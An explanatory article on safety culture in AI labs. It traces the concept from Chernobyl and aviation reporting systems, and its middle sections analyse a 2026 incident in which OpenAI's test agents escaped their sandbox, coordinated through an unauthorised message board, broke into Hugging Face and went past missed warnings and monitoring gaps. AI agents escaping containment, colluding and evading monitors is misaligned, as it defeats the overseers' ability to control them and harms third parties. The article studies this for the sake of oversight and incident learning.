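# Safety culture in AI labs: early reporting, internal red teams and dissent

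## What a safety culture is and how it differs from a written policy

A safety culture is the habits and expectations about risk that people in an organisation share and act on when no rule or inspector forces them to. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, and safety specialists later applied it to aviation, medicine and oil production. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), safety culture includes how early staff report problems, what the company does about faults its own testers find, and what happens to people who openly disagree with their leaders.

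A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Companies divide the work differently, but research and engineering teams generally train the models, and evaluation teams measure what a model can do and how it behaves. An internal red team tries to make the company's own model or safeguards fail, to find faults that ordinary tests miss. Senior executives normally decide whether to release a model, with advice from product, security, legal and safety staff. A safety team or committee oversees the work from inside the company, and the board of directors oversees the executives. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can also cause harm while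 the company uses it only internally, so public release is not the only decision that matters.

### Origins in the nuclear industry

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in the Soviet Union. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. It expanded on the term in 1988 but left the meaning open to interpretation and gave no guidance on how to assess a culture. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), usually cited as INSAG-4, addressed both gaps.

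INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants. The definition covers both the framework that managers set up and how staff respond to it. INSAG held that good practices are necessary but not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It expected every reader of its description to answer, "But this is what we do already", so it proposed questions to put to staff at various levels, such as whether they follow procedures strictly when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), widens the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general.

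In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the psychologist James Reason describes the lack of a safety culture at Chernobyl. By his account, the plant's managers were running an experiment to improve safety, testing whether a turbine still spinning after a power failure could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Other power stations had declined to run the test because it meant bypassing safety systems. The Chernobyl operators had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid, and in the last half hour they disabled one safety system after another to finish the test. They knew of few earlier accidents to learn from, because the Soviet authorities kept them secret even from people in the industry.

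Later writers put less of the blame on the operators. In a 2026 paper on AI and past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues stress that the operators insisted they had followed procedure, and that the investigation found no specific component failure or departure from procedure. On their reading, the fault lay in how the reactor's design, its poorly recorded modifications and its operation interacted. In both accounts, the hazard was present in the organisation before the night shift touched the controls.

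Some people want AI labs to borrow safety standards as well as vocabulary. KLVI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called in October 2026 for AI safety measures similar to nuclear standards.

### Reason's components and just culture

James Reason described a safety culture as partly something an organisation *is* (the beliefs and values of its members) and partly something it *has* (its structures, controls and policies). Managers can change the second much more easily than the first.

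The goal, in Reason's account, is an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system know its current hazards. Accidents in well-defended systems are too rare to teach anyone much, so the knowledge has to come from incidents, regular checks and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Flight Safety Australia's *Making excellence possible* gives short definitions of the components that support this goal:

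- In a reporting culture, people are willing to report errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, people trust that they can supply safety information, and they know where the line runs between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.
- In a flexible culture, people defer to expertise regardless of rank.
- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its safety information and carries out major reforms when it needs to.

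The first two depend on each other, because few people will confess a mistake to a manager who punishes mistakes. Reason thinks a complete amnesty would not work either, because staff usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and managers who let them carry on lose credibility. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), on occurrence reporting in European civil aviation, puts this compromise into law. It defines a just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts" are not tolerated.

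Reason showed how hard the line is to draw with an example of three aircraft technicians who each miss a crack in a fuselage at night. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires. The second walks underneath with a flashlight to save effort. The third does the same, but only because the stand is broken, no strong lights are available and the aircraft is about to leave. The second and third both break the rule, but Reason blamed only the second and held the company responsible for the third case. For such cases Reason recommended the substitution test, in which one asks whether another person from the same workplace, with similar training, would probably have acted in the same way. If so, punishment serves no purpose. In an AI lab, the test would separate an engineer who overlooked a failed safety evaluation because the results page hid it from one who switched the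 evaluation off to save an afternoon.

The test does not remove the difficulty. *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022), a guide for European air traffic management, cautions that the line that defines a just culture also makes one hard to put into practice, because labels such as "negligence" are less self-evident than they look.

### Psychological safety

Unlike just culture, which concerns how an organisation responds after an error, psychological safety concerns what people expect before they speak. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as a team's shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team can ask a question, admit an error or contradict a colleague without expecting punishment or humiliation.

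Psychological safety is a belief that belongs to a team, so two teams in the same company can differ. It is also different from friendliness, because a close-knit group can suppress disagreement, as Psych Safety notes in its summary of Edmondson's paper, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. In *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025) list six misconceptions, including that psychological safety means job security and that it is a policy. A team builds it "interaction by interaction", as they put it (quoted by Patient Safety Learning).

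### Westrum's scale

In 1988 the sociologist Ron Westrum proposed classifying organisations by how they handle information, especially information that something is wrong. In a pathological organisation, people use information to fight for personal power. In a bureaucratic one they protect rules and departments, and in a generative one they focus on the mission. *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies* (Geraghty) includes a table showing how each type treats people who bring bad news: pathological organisations "shoot" them, bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train them.

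The US government provided an example of the pathological type in 2003, when the chief actuary of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, prepared budget estimates that disturbed the administration. The head of the agency threatened to fire the actuary for talking about them. In the bureaucratic type, information can fail to reach the people who need it without anyone intending harm. On 11 September 2001, New York police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse, but did not get the warning to the firefighters inside because the standard channels between the two departments were inadequate for the emergency.

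The example of the generative type is Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts. In 1999 a urologist there noticed two patients with prostate cancer whose earlier biopsies had come back negative. The hospital checked 279 biopsies and found 20 wrong diagnoses. It then hired consultants to check some 6,000 more, told the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. It later reported no measurable damage to its workload or finances.

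These cases fit the scale well, but they were picked to illustrate it, so the fit is weak evidence for the scale. There have been few systematic tests. In hospitals, some tests found a link between the type of culture and patients' outcomes, while others did not. The scale also measures how information moves, which is related to safety but not the same thing.

Patrick Hudson, who studied the oil and gas industry, extended the scale to five steps: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. A calculative organisation has safety systems and checks that people use them, but its staff can lapse into following them mechanically. Flight Safety Australia repeats Hudson's example of the Deepwater Horizon oil platform, where 100 staff were handing in 110 safety cards a day shortly before the blowout that killed 11 workers.

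### Policy and practice

A written policy states what should happen, while a safety culture shows in what people do when following the policy would lose them time, money or status. Aviation companies that already have a safety management system (the formal rules and processes for handling risk) may ask why they also need a safety culture. SKYbrary's *Safety Culture* answers that staff may not follow the rules if they believe their superiors' real priority is "moving traffic".

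The Royal Navy of the later nineteenth century is an extreme case of behaviour conflicting with stated values. Britain was not at war with any major power, and captains won promotion by keeping their ships shiny. Reason recounts that crews lifted the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water, though no policy called for this. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, recommended looking for such conflicts because they reveal an organisation's underlying assumptions.

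Frontier labs publish many of their policies on severe risks in safety frameworks, which state the dangers a lab tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks and gave eight companies 10% or lower for risk culture. These low scores reflect how little the companies have written about risk culture. Readers can't tell from the documents how staff behave.

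An invented case shows how far a lab's safety culture can differ from its written policy. Two days before a launch, a tester finds that a safeguard against requests for help with a dangerous pathogen fails in 6 of 40 attempts when the user spreads the request over three messages. The lab's policy requires testers to log every such failure with a severity grade, and a grade of "high" halts the launch until a review panel meets.

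In a lab that has only the written policy, the tester logs the fault as high. The tester's manager, who has promised the launch date to the sales department, asks in a private message whether 6 in 40 is really high, and mentions that the last person to use that grade turned out to be wrong. Nobody orders the tester to change the grade, but the tester lowers it to medium, which allows a fix after release, and the launch goes ahead on time. Every form is complete, and an auditor who read the log would find a medium fault that staff handled correctly. The next tester who finds a fault late grades it medium from the start.

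In a lab with both the policy and the culture, the tester logs the same grade, and the manager asks what a colleague would need to reproduce the result. The panel meets the next morning. The head of product agrees to a four-day delay and loses a press event. Further tests show that a second filter catches most of the harmful answers, so the fault was smaller than it first looked. The head of product tells the staff this and thanks the tester anyway, and the report does not hurt the tester's next pay review.

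How the lab treats the partly false alarm probably matters more for future reports than the delay does, since anyone who reports early has incomplete evidence. IAEA guidance made a related point about nuclear plants in 1991, that managers can show staff their priorities by how they discuss a restart delayed for safety reasons.

### Whether a company can install a safety culture

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues warned against trying to resemble a lab like the second one by listing what it does and adopting each item. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance.) Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they object that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system.

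The argument starts from systems safety, the engineering discipline that treats accidents as products of a whole system. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified, so safety is a property of the components, people and incentives together. A red team or a reporting form is one more component, and its effect depends on the authority and incentives around it. A culture can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

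Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department and an internal stress test, and the test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance: people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because it has not yet led to harm.

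Reason was more hopeful, and wrote that organisations can engineer a safe culture through ordinary, practical measures. In his view, argument seldom changes adults' beliefs, but regularly doing something under an organisation's controls can lead people to believe in it. Kroll and colleagues recommend many of the same measures, but differ from Reason on whether they change an organisation's beliefs or leave the old beliefs in place when money is at stake.

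Neither paper settles this with data. Kroll and colleagues draw mainly on disasters, which cannot show how many organisations had the same weaknesses but avoided disaster. They also dismiss the study of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI, though such study is a large part of what labs' safety frameworks are for. Their argument about organisations does not depend on that view.

Labs have adopted practices such as internal red teams and safety frameworks, but these can become formalities. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate to a team had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic or when colleagues saw it as a procedural exercise. An internal red team therefore needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Without these, it may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. Documents such as safety frameworks help if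 staff use them to make real decisions, but can otherwise become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals".

The lesson for launch gates is to agree in advance which findings will be decisive. These gates are the required decisions a lab makes on safety evidence before it trains, uses or releases a model. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large internet services running. Its practitioners set an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail before new launches stop. Leaders can often override the limit, but the discipline deliberately makes doing so burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. The arrangement works because companies have a long-term business interest in avoiding downtime. Where safety runs against a company's interests in both the short and the long term, Kroll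 and colleagues conclude, the commitment has to come from outside forces such as regulation.

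## How a warning reaches a decision, and where it gets lost

A warning inside a lab has to pass through six steps. Someone notices something odd, recognises it as a safety matter and reports it. Someone then rates how serious it is, a person with authority acts on it, and the person who reported it hears the result.

Warning signs go unnoticed when nobody is watching, and an evaluation of an AI system can easily produce more text than its testers have time to read. They go unrecognized when they look like ordinary nuisances. Engineers who often see models cheat on tests may blame the next case on a faulty test, even if this time the model left its test environment in order to cheat. Warning signs go unreported when staff do not know whom to tell, assume that another team already knows, or expect to suffer for speaking up.

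Rating a warning too low lets dangerous work continue, and repeatedly rating warnings too high teaches colleagues to ignore the ratings. The person on duty also tends to see one event at a time, so they may give low ratings to three events that share a cause. A warning fails to stop dangerous work when the person who understands the danger cannot stop the work and the person who can stop it has a launch date to meet. It also fails when someone acts promptly on the wrong problem. An engineer who never hears the result of a report cannot point out that the decision-maker misunderstood it, and has less reason to write another.

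If each of the five steps up to action works 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of warnings lead to action. Real failures are probably linked, because the deadline that keeps an engineer quiet also puts pressure on the manager. The lost warnings would then cluster in the projects under the most pressure.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the dates when its staff and monitoring tools picked up signs of trouble before the break-in. The agents had been writing files to a shared internal service since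 20 April, and from 12 May they left each other notes there, which grew into an unauthorised message board. As far as is known, an internal team was the first to notice, in late May.

| Date (2026) | Sign | Who saw it | How far it went | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board | OpenAI's report records no action |
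| 27 June | Suspicious scanning of the internal network | A monitoring tool, then responders, who traced it to a hacking evaluation and the message board | On-call response staff | They advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed under the agents' activity | A monitoring system, then responders, who found that someone had gained administrator control | Leaders responsible for incident response | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
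| 8–13 July | Renewed internet access, a new message board and the break-in itself | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as the report records | Nowhere | The evaluations continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI staff | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | A monitoring tool, then security staff | Executive leadership | OpenAI stopped the evaluations, linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

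The late-May sighting got past the first step and was then lost. OpenAI has not said which team made it, whether the team considered it a safety matter, or whether anyone reported it. The failure could therefore have been in recognizing the problem, in reporting it, or in passing the report on to the leaders.

On 27 June the warning got much further. Responders traced the alert to its source and saw the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI does not explain why. When the shared service collapsed a week later, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know that the board existed.

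Staff responded quickly on 5 July, and their response was sensible as computer security. They found the weakness, closed it and told the software's maker the next day. But they were repairing software, and they did not establish why the agents were coordinating at all. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board only as a side effect. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and six minutes after midnight (UTC) the agents were on the internet again.

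OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton told the Black Hat conference that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. After the disclosure, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. It linked the attack to its own models only after an internal alert on 19 July led it to credentials that Hugging Face recognised.

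OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", which admits a failure. Sabin (2026) also described a failure in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

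Hindsight makes any such timeline look clearer than it was. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its on-call staff handled that June, or how many of those alerts proved harmless. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot use Reason's substitution test to judge whether another trained responder would have made the same decision on 27 June.

### Warnings that went to the top

Other warnings went straight to top executives. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed them to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging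 Face incident*, reproduces a further passage in which the two employees said that no extra security measures followed, so the warning was lost after the executives had received and answered it.

The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous, and the published passages do not establish that the emails were about the test systems the agents later escaped from. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports the reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes every safety report seriously, has dedicated internal channels for raising concerns, and has slowed some of its AI development. Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions.

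Some OpenAI staff raised security concerns internally before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

There may have been a fourth sign in June. On 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June and cut off the agents' access. Blumenthal (2026) asked when the company found out and why it had not disclosed the episode. If the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI acted on this sign before the break-in, again without connecting it to the others.

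### Normalisation of deviance at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had come to accept damage to those rings.

The design allowed for no damage to the seal. Engineers first found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and let the shuttle fly again. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers and managers again officially acknowledged the warning sign, reviewed the evidence, declared the risk acceptable and launched. Each safe return seemed to confirm the previous decision, and everyone came to expect the damage.

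On the evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. They could not prove that cold had caused the damage on earlier flights, because a flight in warm weather had also come back with damage. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed the rules, and that NASA's approved procedure for reviewing and accepting risks had led them to accept this one.

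Vaughan's book gives two other explanations, which people quote less often. Pressure to keep to the flight schedule had become part of NASA's routine, so it no longer felt like pressure. And dividing the work among separate units kept people from seeing what others knew, even when nobody was hiding anything. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy".

### Whether it fits OpenAI

Normalisation of deviance can explain the Hugging Face incident only if roughly the same people repeatedly saw agents misbehave, looked into it, accepted it and carried on. Some evidence suggests they did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. Blumenthal quotes another remark to TIME, in which a staff member said that the incident felt like a big warning shot from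 outside, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff who patch one escape after another and resume the tests are doing something close to what the shuttle engineers did. The advice of 27 June to let the evaluation run also fits this pattern.

Vaughan's structural secrecy fits the rest of the record better than normalisation does. The shuttle engineers had more than four years to get used to damaged seals, while about six weeks passed between the late-May sighting and the break-in. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board, so they could not have grown used to it. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the many evaluations running at once, and that the system the models ran on was not monitored by default. These problems, together with the lack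 of a clear owner for this kind of misbehaviour, account for why the May sighting went no further and for the silence between 8 and 19 July.

OpenAI's own analysis also emphasises monitoring. The company estimates that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had tuned its monitors after the incident to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it. Nor does an alert guarantee intervention. When a tool raised one on 27 June, responders correctly identified the source but left the evaluation running.

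If the two employees' account is right, executives had heard that monitoring during tests was inadequate and put the schedule first, so the gap in monitoring was not simply an oversight either. Production pressure would explain why the gap remained, and unclear ownership would explain why individual signs then went unaddressed. Normalisation remains a plausible explanation for the decision of 27 June in particular, but only the responders' reasons could confirm it, and OpenAI has not published them.

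### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes to several steps of the path. To make problems easier to notice, it now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations with tool use, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the incident.

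To help staff recognise and rate warnings, OpenAI is drawing up a severity scale that lists the behaviours they must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will cover employees' concerns as well as automated alerts. It will specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Much of this was still at the planning stage in August.

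The most concrete rule sets a 30-minute limit. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish in that time that the alert is false. On 27 June the evaluation kept running because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the work stops unless staff can show that the alert is false. Thiokol's engineers later testified that in 1986 they felt they had the opposite burden, to prove that the launch was unsafe.

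The rule takes effect only once someone or something has graded an alert as severe, and a team that has to pause expensive work several times a week will be tempted to dismiss alerts as false alarms. The monitors can also miss things. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, according to the 22 October entry in METR's *Updates*.

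The sixth step is missing from the announced changes. OpenAI describes how an employee's concern will reach the right team, but not how the employee will find out what the team decided.

### What the investigations left out

OpenAI's report describes the agents' actions almost hour by hour but includes little about why the company's staff acted as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that it contains essentially no reasoning from employees and little reflection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it also omits the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. OpenAI says that the report concentrates on technical lessons, and that a separate review of how staff detected and responded to the early signs is still going on.

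The outside investigators could not fill this gap. At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at the company's offices for a total of six days to understand how the agents behaved. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation process, according to METR's summary, which beSpacific (2026) reproduced. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, with most of the work on the final week, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It therefore did not cover the late-May sighting. The decisions of 27 June and 5 July fell within its dates, but the investigators' task was to study the agents' behaviour.

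Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also criticised other terms of the investigation. The investigators received much of the data late, and it greatly changed their understanding of the agents' goals. They could not use the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself involved in the incident, to analyse a large part of it. Jackson and Ford mainly object that a company with a financial interest in the outcome chose who investigated it and what they saw.

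In OpenAI's defense, it was more open with the investigators than it had to be, and when the first two days showed that the data was too limited, it invited them back twice. It had cut off access to the main model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings in the company's report. The investigators took no payment, and METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They thanked the company for about 1,300 agent transcripts and for conversations with staff, and called the arrangement "an excellent precedent", as Redwood Research records. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all, and accept that there could be legitimate reasons for a narrow scope given the short time.

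The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it, so their thanks are not an endorsement of the company's version of events. The public's information about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own account and from what employees have told journalists.

US Senator Blumenthal asked when the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company's response with 16 questions, as midian182 reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

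### METR's proposal

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It said independent researchers should lead those investigations or at least review them closely. In May, METR had documented 44 such incidents across the industry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

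An investigation of this kind would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they tried to deceive anyone. It would then look for causes, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would remove them. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. A more thorough inquiry would retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

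In August, METR's own researchers had only part of this access. They talked to staff and read many transcripts, but they could not run the main model and were not allowed to examine the earlier incidents in training.

METR's questions are mostly about why the agents misbehaved. An investigator who answered all of them might still not know why the May sighting led to no action or why the on-call staff let the evaluation run in June, unless the staff interviews also covered those decisions. The log could help more directly. If the team had logged the message board in late May, the responders who found it on 27 June could have looked up the entry, seen that the problem was a month old, and rated it as a recurring problem instead of a single odd event.

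According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR suggests starting with narrower inquiries to get the basic facts out sooner. OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, eight days after it published its report on the incident.

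## Rewarding people who report problems early

An incident log like the one METR proposed can hold only what people choose to report. An employee who reports something odd often gains little, and may lose time, goodwill or even a job. An organisation can change this by paying for reports, acting on more of them, or making them safer to file. Aviation, manufacturing and software companies have tried versions of each, with different side effects.

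### A model of the decision to report

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A person reports a problem when

r + a·b > t + p·L

- r is the reward for reporting.
- a is the chance that the report changes anything.
- b is the value the person puts on a fix.
- t is the time and effort that reporting takes.
- p is the chance of retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm because of the report.
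- L is what retaliation would cost the person.

Suppose an engineer at a lab sees an AI agent writing to a folder it has no reason to use. The lab offers no reward for reports, so r = 0. The engineer values a fix at 20 but thinks a report has only a one-in-five chance of leading to one, so a·b = 0.2 × 20 = 4. Writing the report takes effort worth 2. The engineer also sees a 5% chance of retaliation, which would be a loss of 100, so this risk adds 5. The expected benefit of reporting is 4 and the expected loss is 7, so the engineer stays silent, even though the fix is worth ten times the effort of reporting.

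Changing any one of three terms can reverse the decision. If the lab acts on half of all reports (a = 0.5), the comparison becomes 10 against 7. If the chance of retaliation falls to 1% (p = 0.01), it becomes 4 against 3. If the lab pays a flat reward of 4 for every report, it becomes 8 against 7.

For this engineer, the reward and the lower risk of retaliation work equally well, since each leaves a margin of 1. They differ in their effect on other people. Take somebody who has found nothing of value and knows it (b = 0), and who has no reason to fear retaliation (p = 0):

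| Change | Engineer with a real concern | Person with a worthless finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 against 7: silent | 0 against 2: silent |
| Lab acts on more reports (a = 0.5) | 10 against 7: reports | 0 against 2: silent |
| Less retaliation (p = 0.01 for the engineer) | 4 against 3: reports | 0 against 2: silent |
| Flat reward (r = 4) | 8 against 7: reports | 4 against 2: reports |

Raising the chance that a report leads to a fix motivates only people who value the fix. Lowering the chance of punishment removes a fear, but reporting still takes effort, and only people who care about the result will make that effort. A flat reward is the same whatever the report contains, so once it outweighs the effort of reporting, people gain by reporting anything. Any of these three changes will also bring reports from people who are sincere but mistaken.

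If a lab instead rewards only reports that prove correct, it discourages early ones. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that investigators will confirm the problem. The expected value of a reward of 8 is then only 1.6, which brings the total for reporting to 5.6, still less than the 7 for staying silent. If the engineer waits for more evidence and becomes 90% sure, the expected value of the same reward rises to 7.2, and reporting becomes the better choice.

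People judge a, the chance that a report leads to action, by what happened to earlier reports. When two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring, the executives answered by talking about the launch schedule, and any colleague who heard of it had reason to expect less from reporting a problem. A lab that acts on most reports but never tells the people who made them can create the same low expectations. This model of reporting leaves out motives such as duty and loyalty, and its terms would be hard to measure inside a real lab.

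### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

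The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to fund a national reporting system and give people an incentive to use it. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA does not enforce aviation rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Anyone can send it a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let its analysts hold jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

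The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system protects people who report. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA can use the strip to ask for more detail, then time-stamps it, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff delete anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA does not ask NASA for these reports and may not use them to punish anyone. These protections do not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

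The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source. In that case it can record the violation, but it imposes no fine and does not suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
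- The person sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

In the model's terms, confidentiality lowers p, and the waiver of penalties rewards early reporting because of its 10-day limit.

The system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846, of which pilots sent 69% and mechanics 3%. Since 1976 it has issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. Reports are also used in a monthly newsletter and research studies, and they contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical stages of a flight. Pilots can't expect any one report to trigger an alert, but people still file in large numbers, which suggests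 that low effort, low risk and the waiver matter a great deal.

The waiver also biases the reports. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so they have more reason to report a mistake that the FAA might discover than a hazard that puts nobody's licence at risk. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* comes with a warning that NASA does not verify the reports, and less than 20% of them enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The reports can therefore show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is.

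Changes in the number of reports are also ambiguous. In a separate programme for charter operators, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gave better safety and the end of winter weather as possible explanations, but said that people might simply be reporting less.

NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The case for it is based on the hazards it has revealed and its record of confidentiality. According to the FAA, nobody had breached that confidentiality as of 2021.

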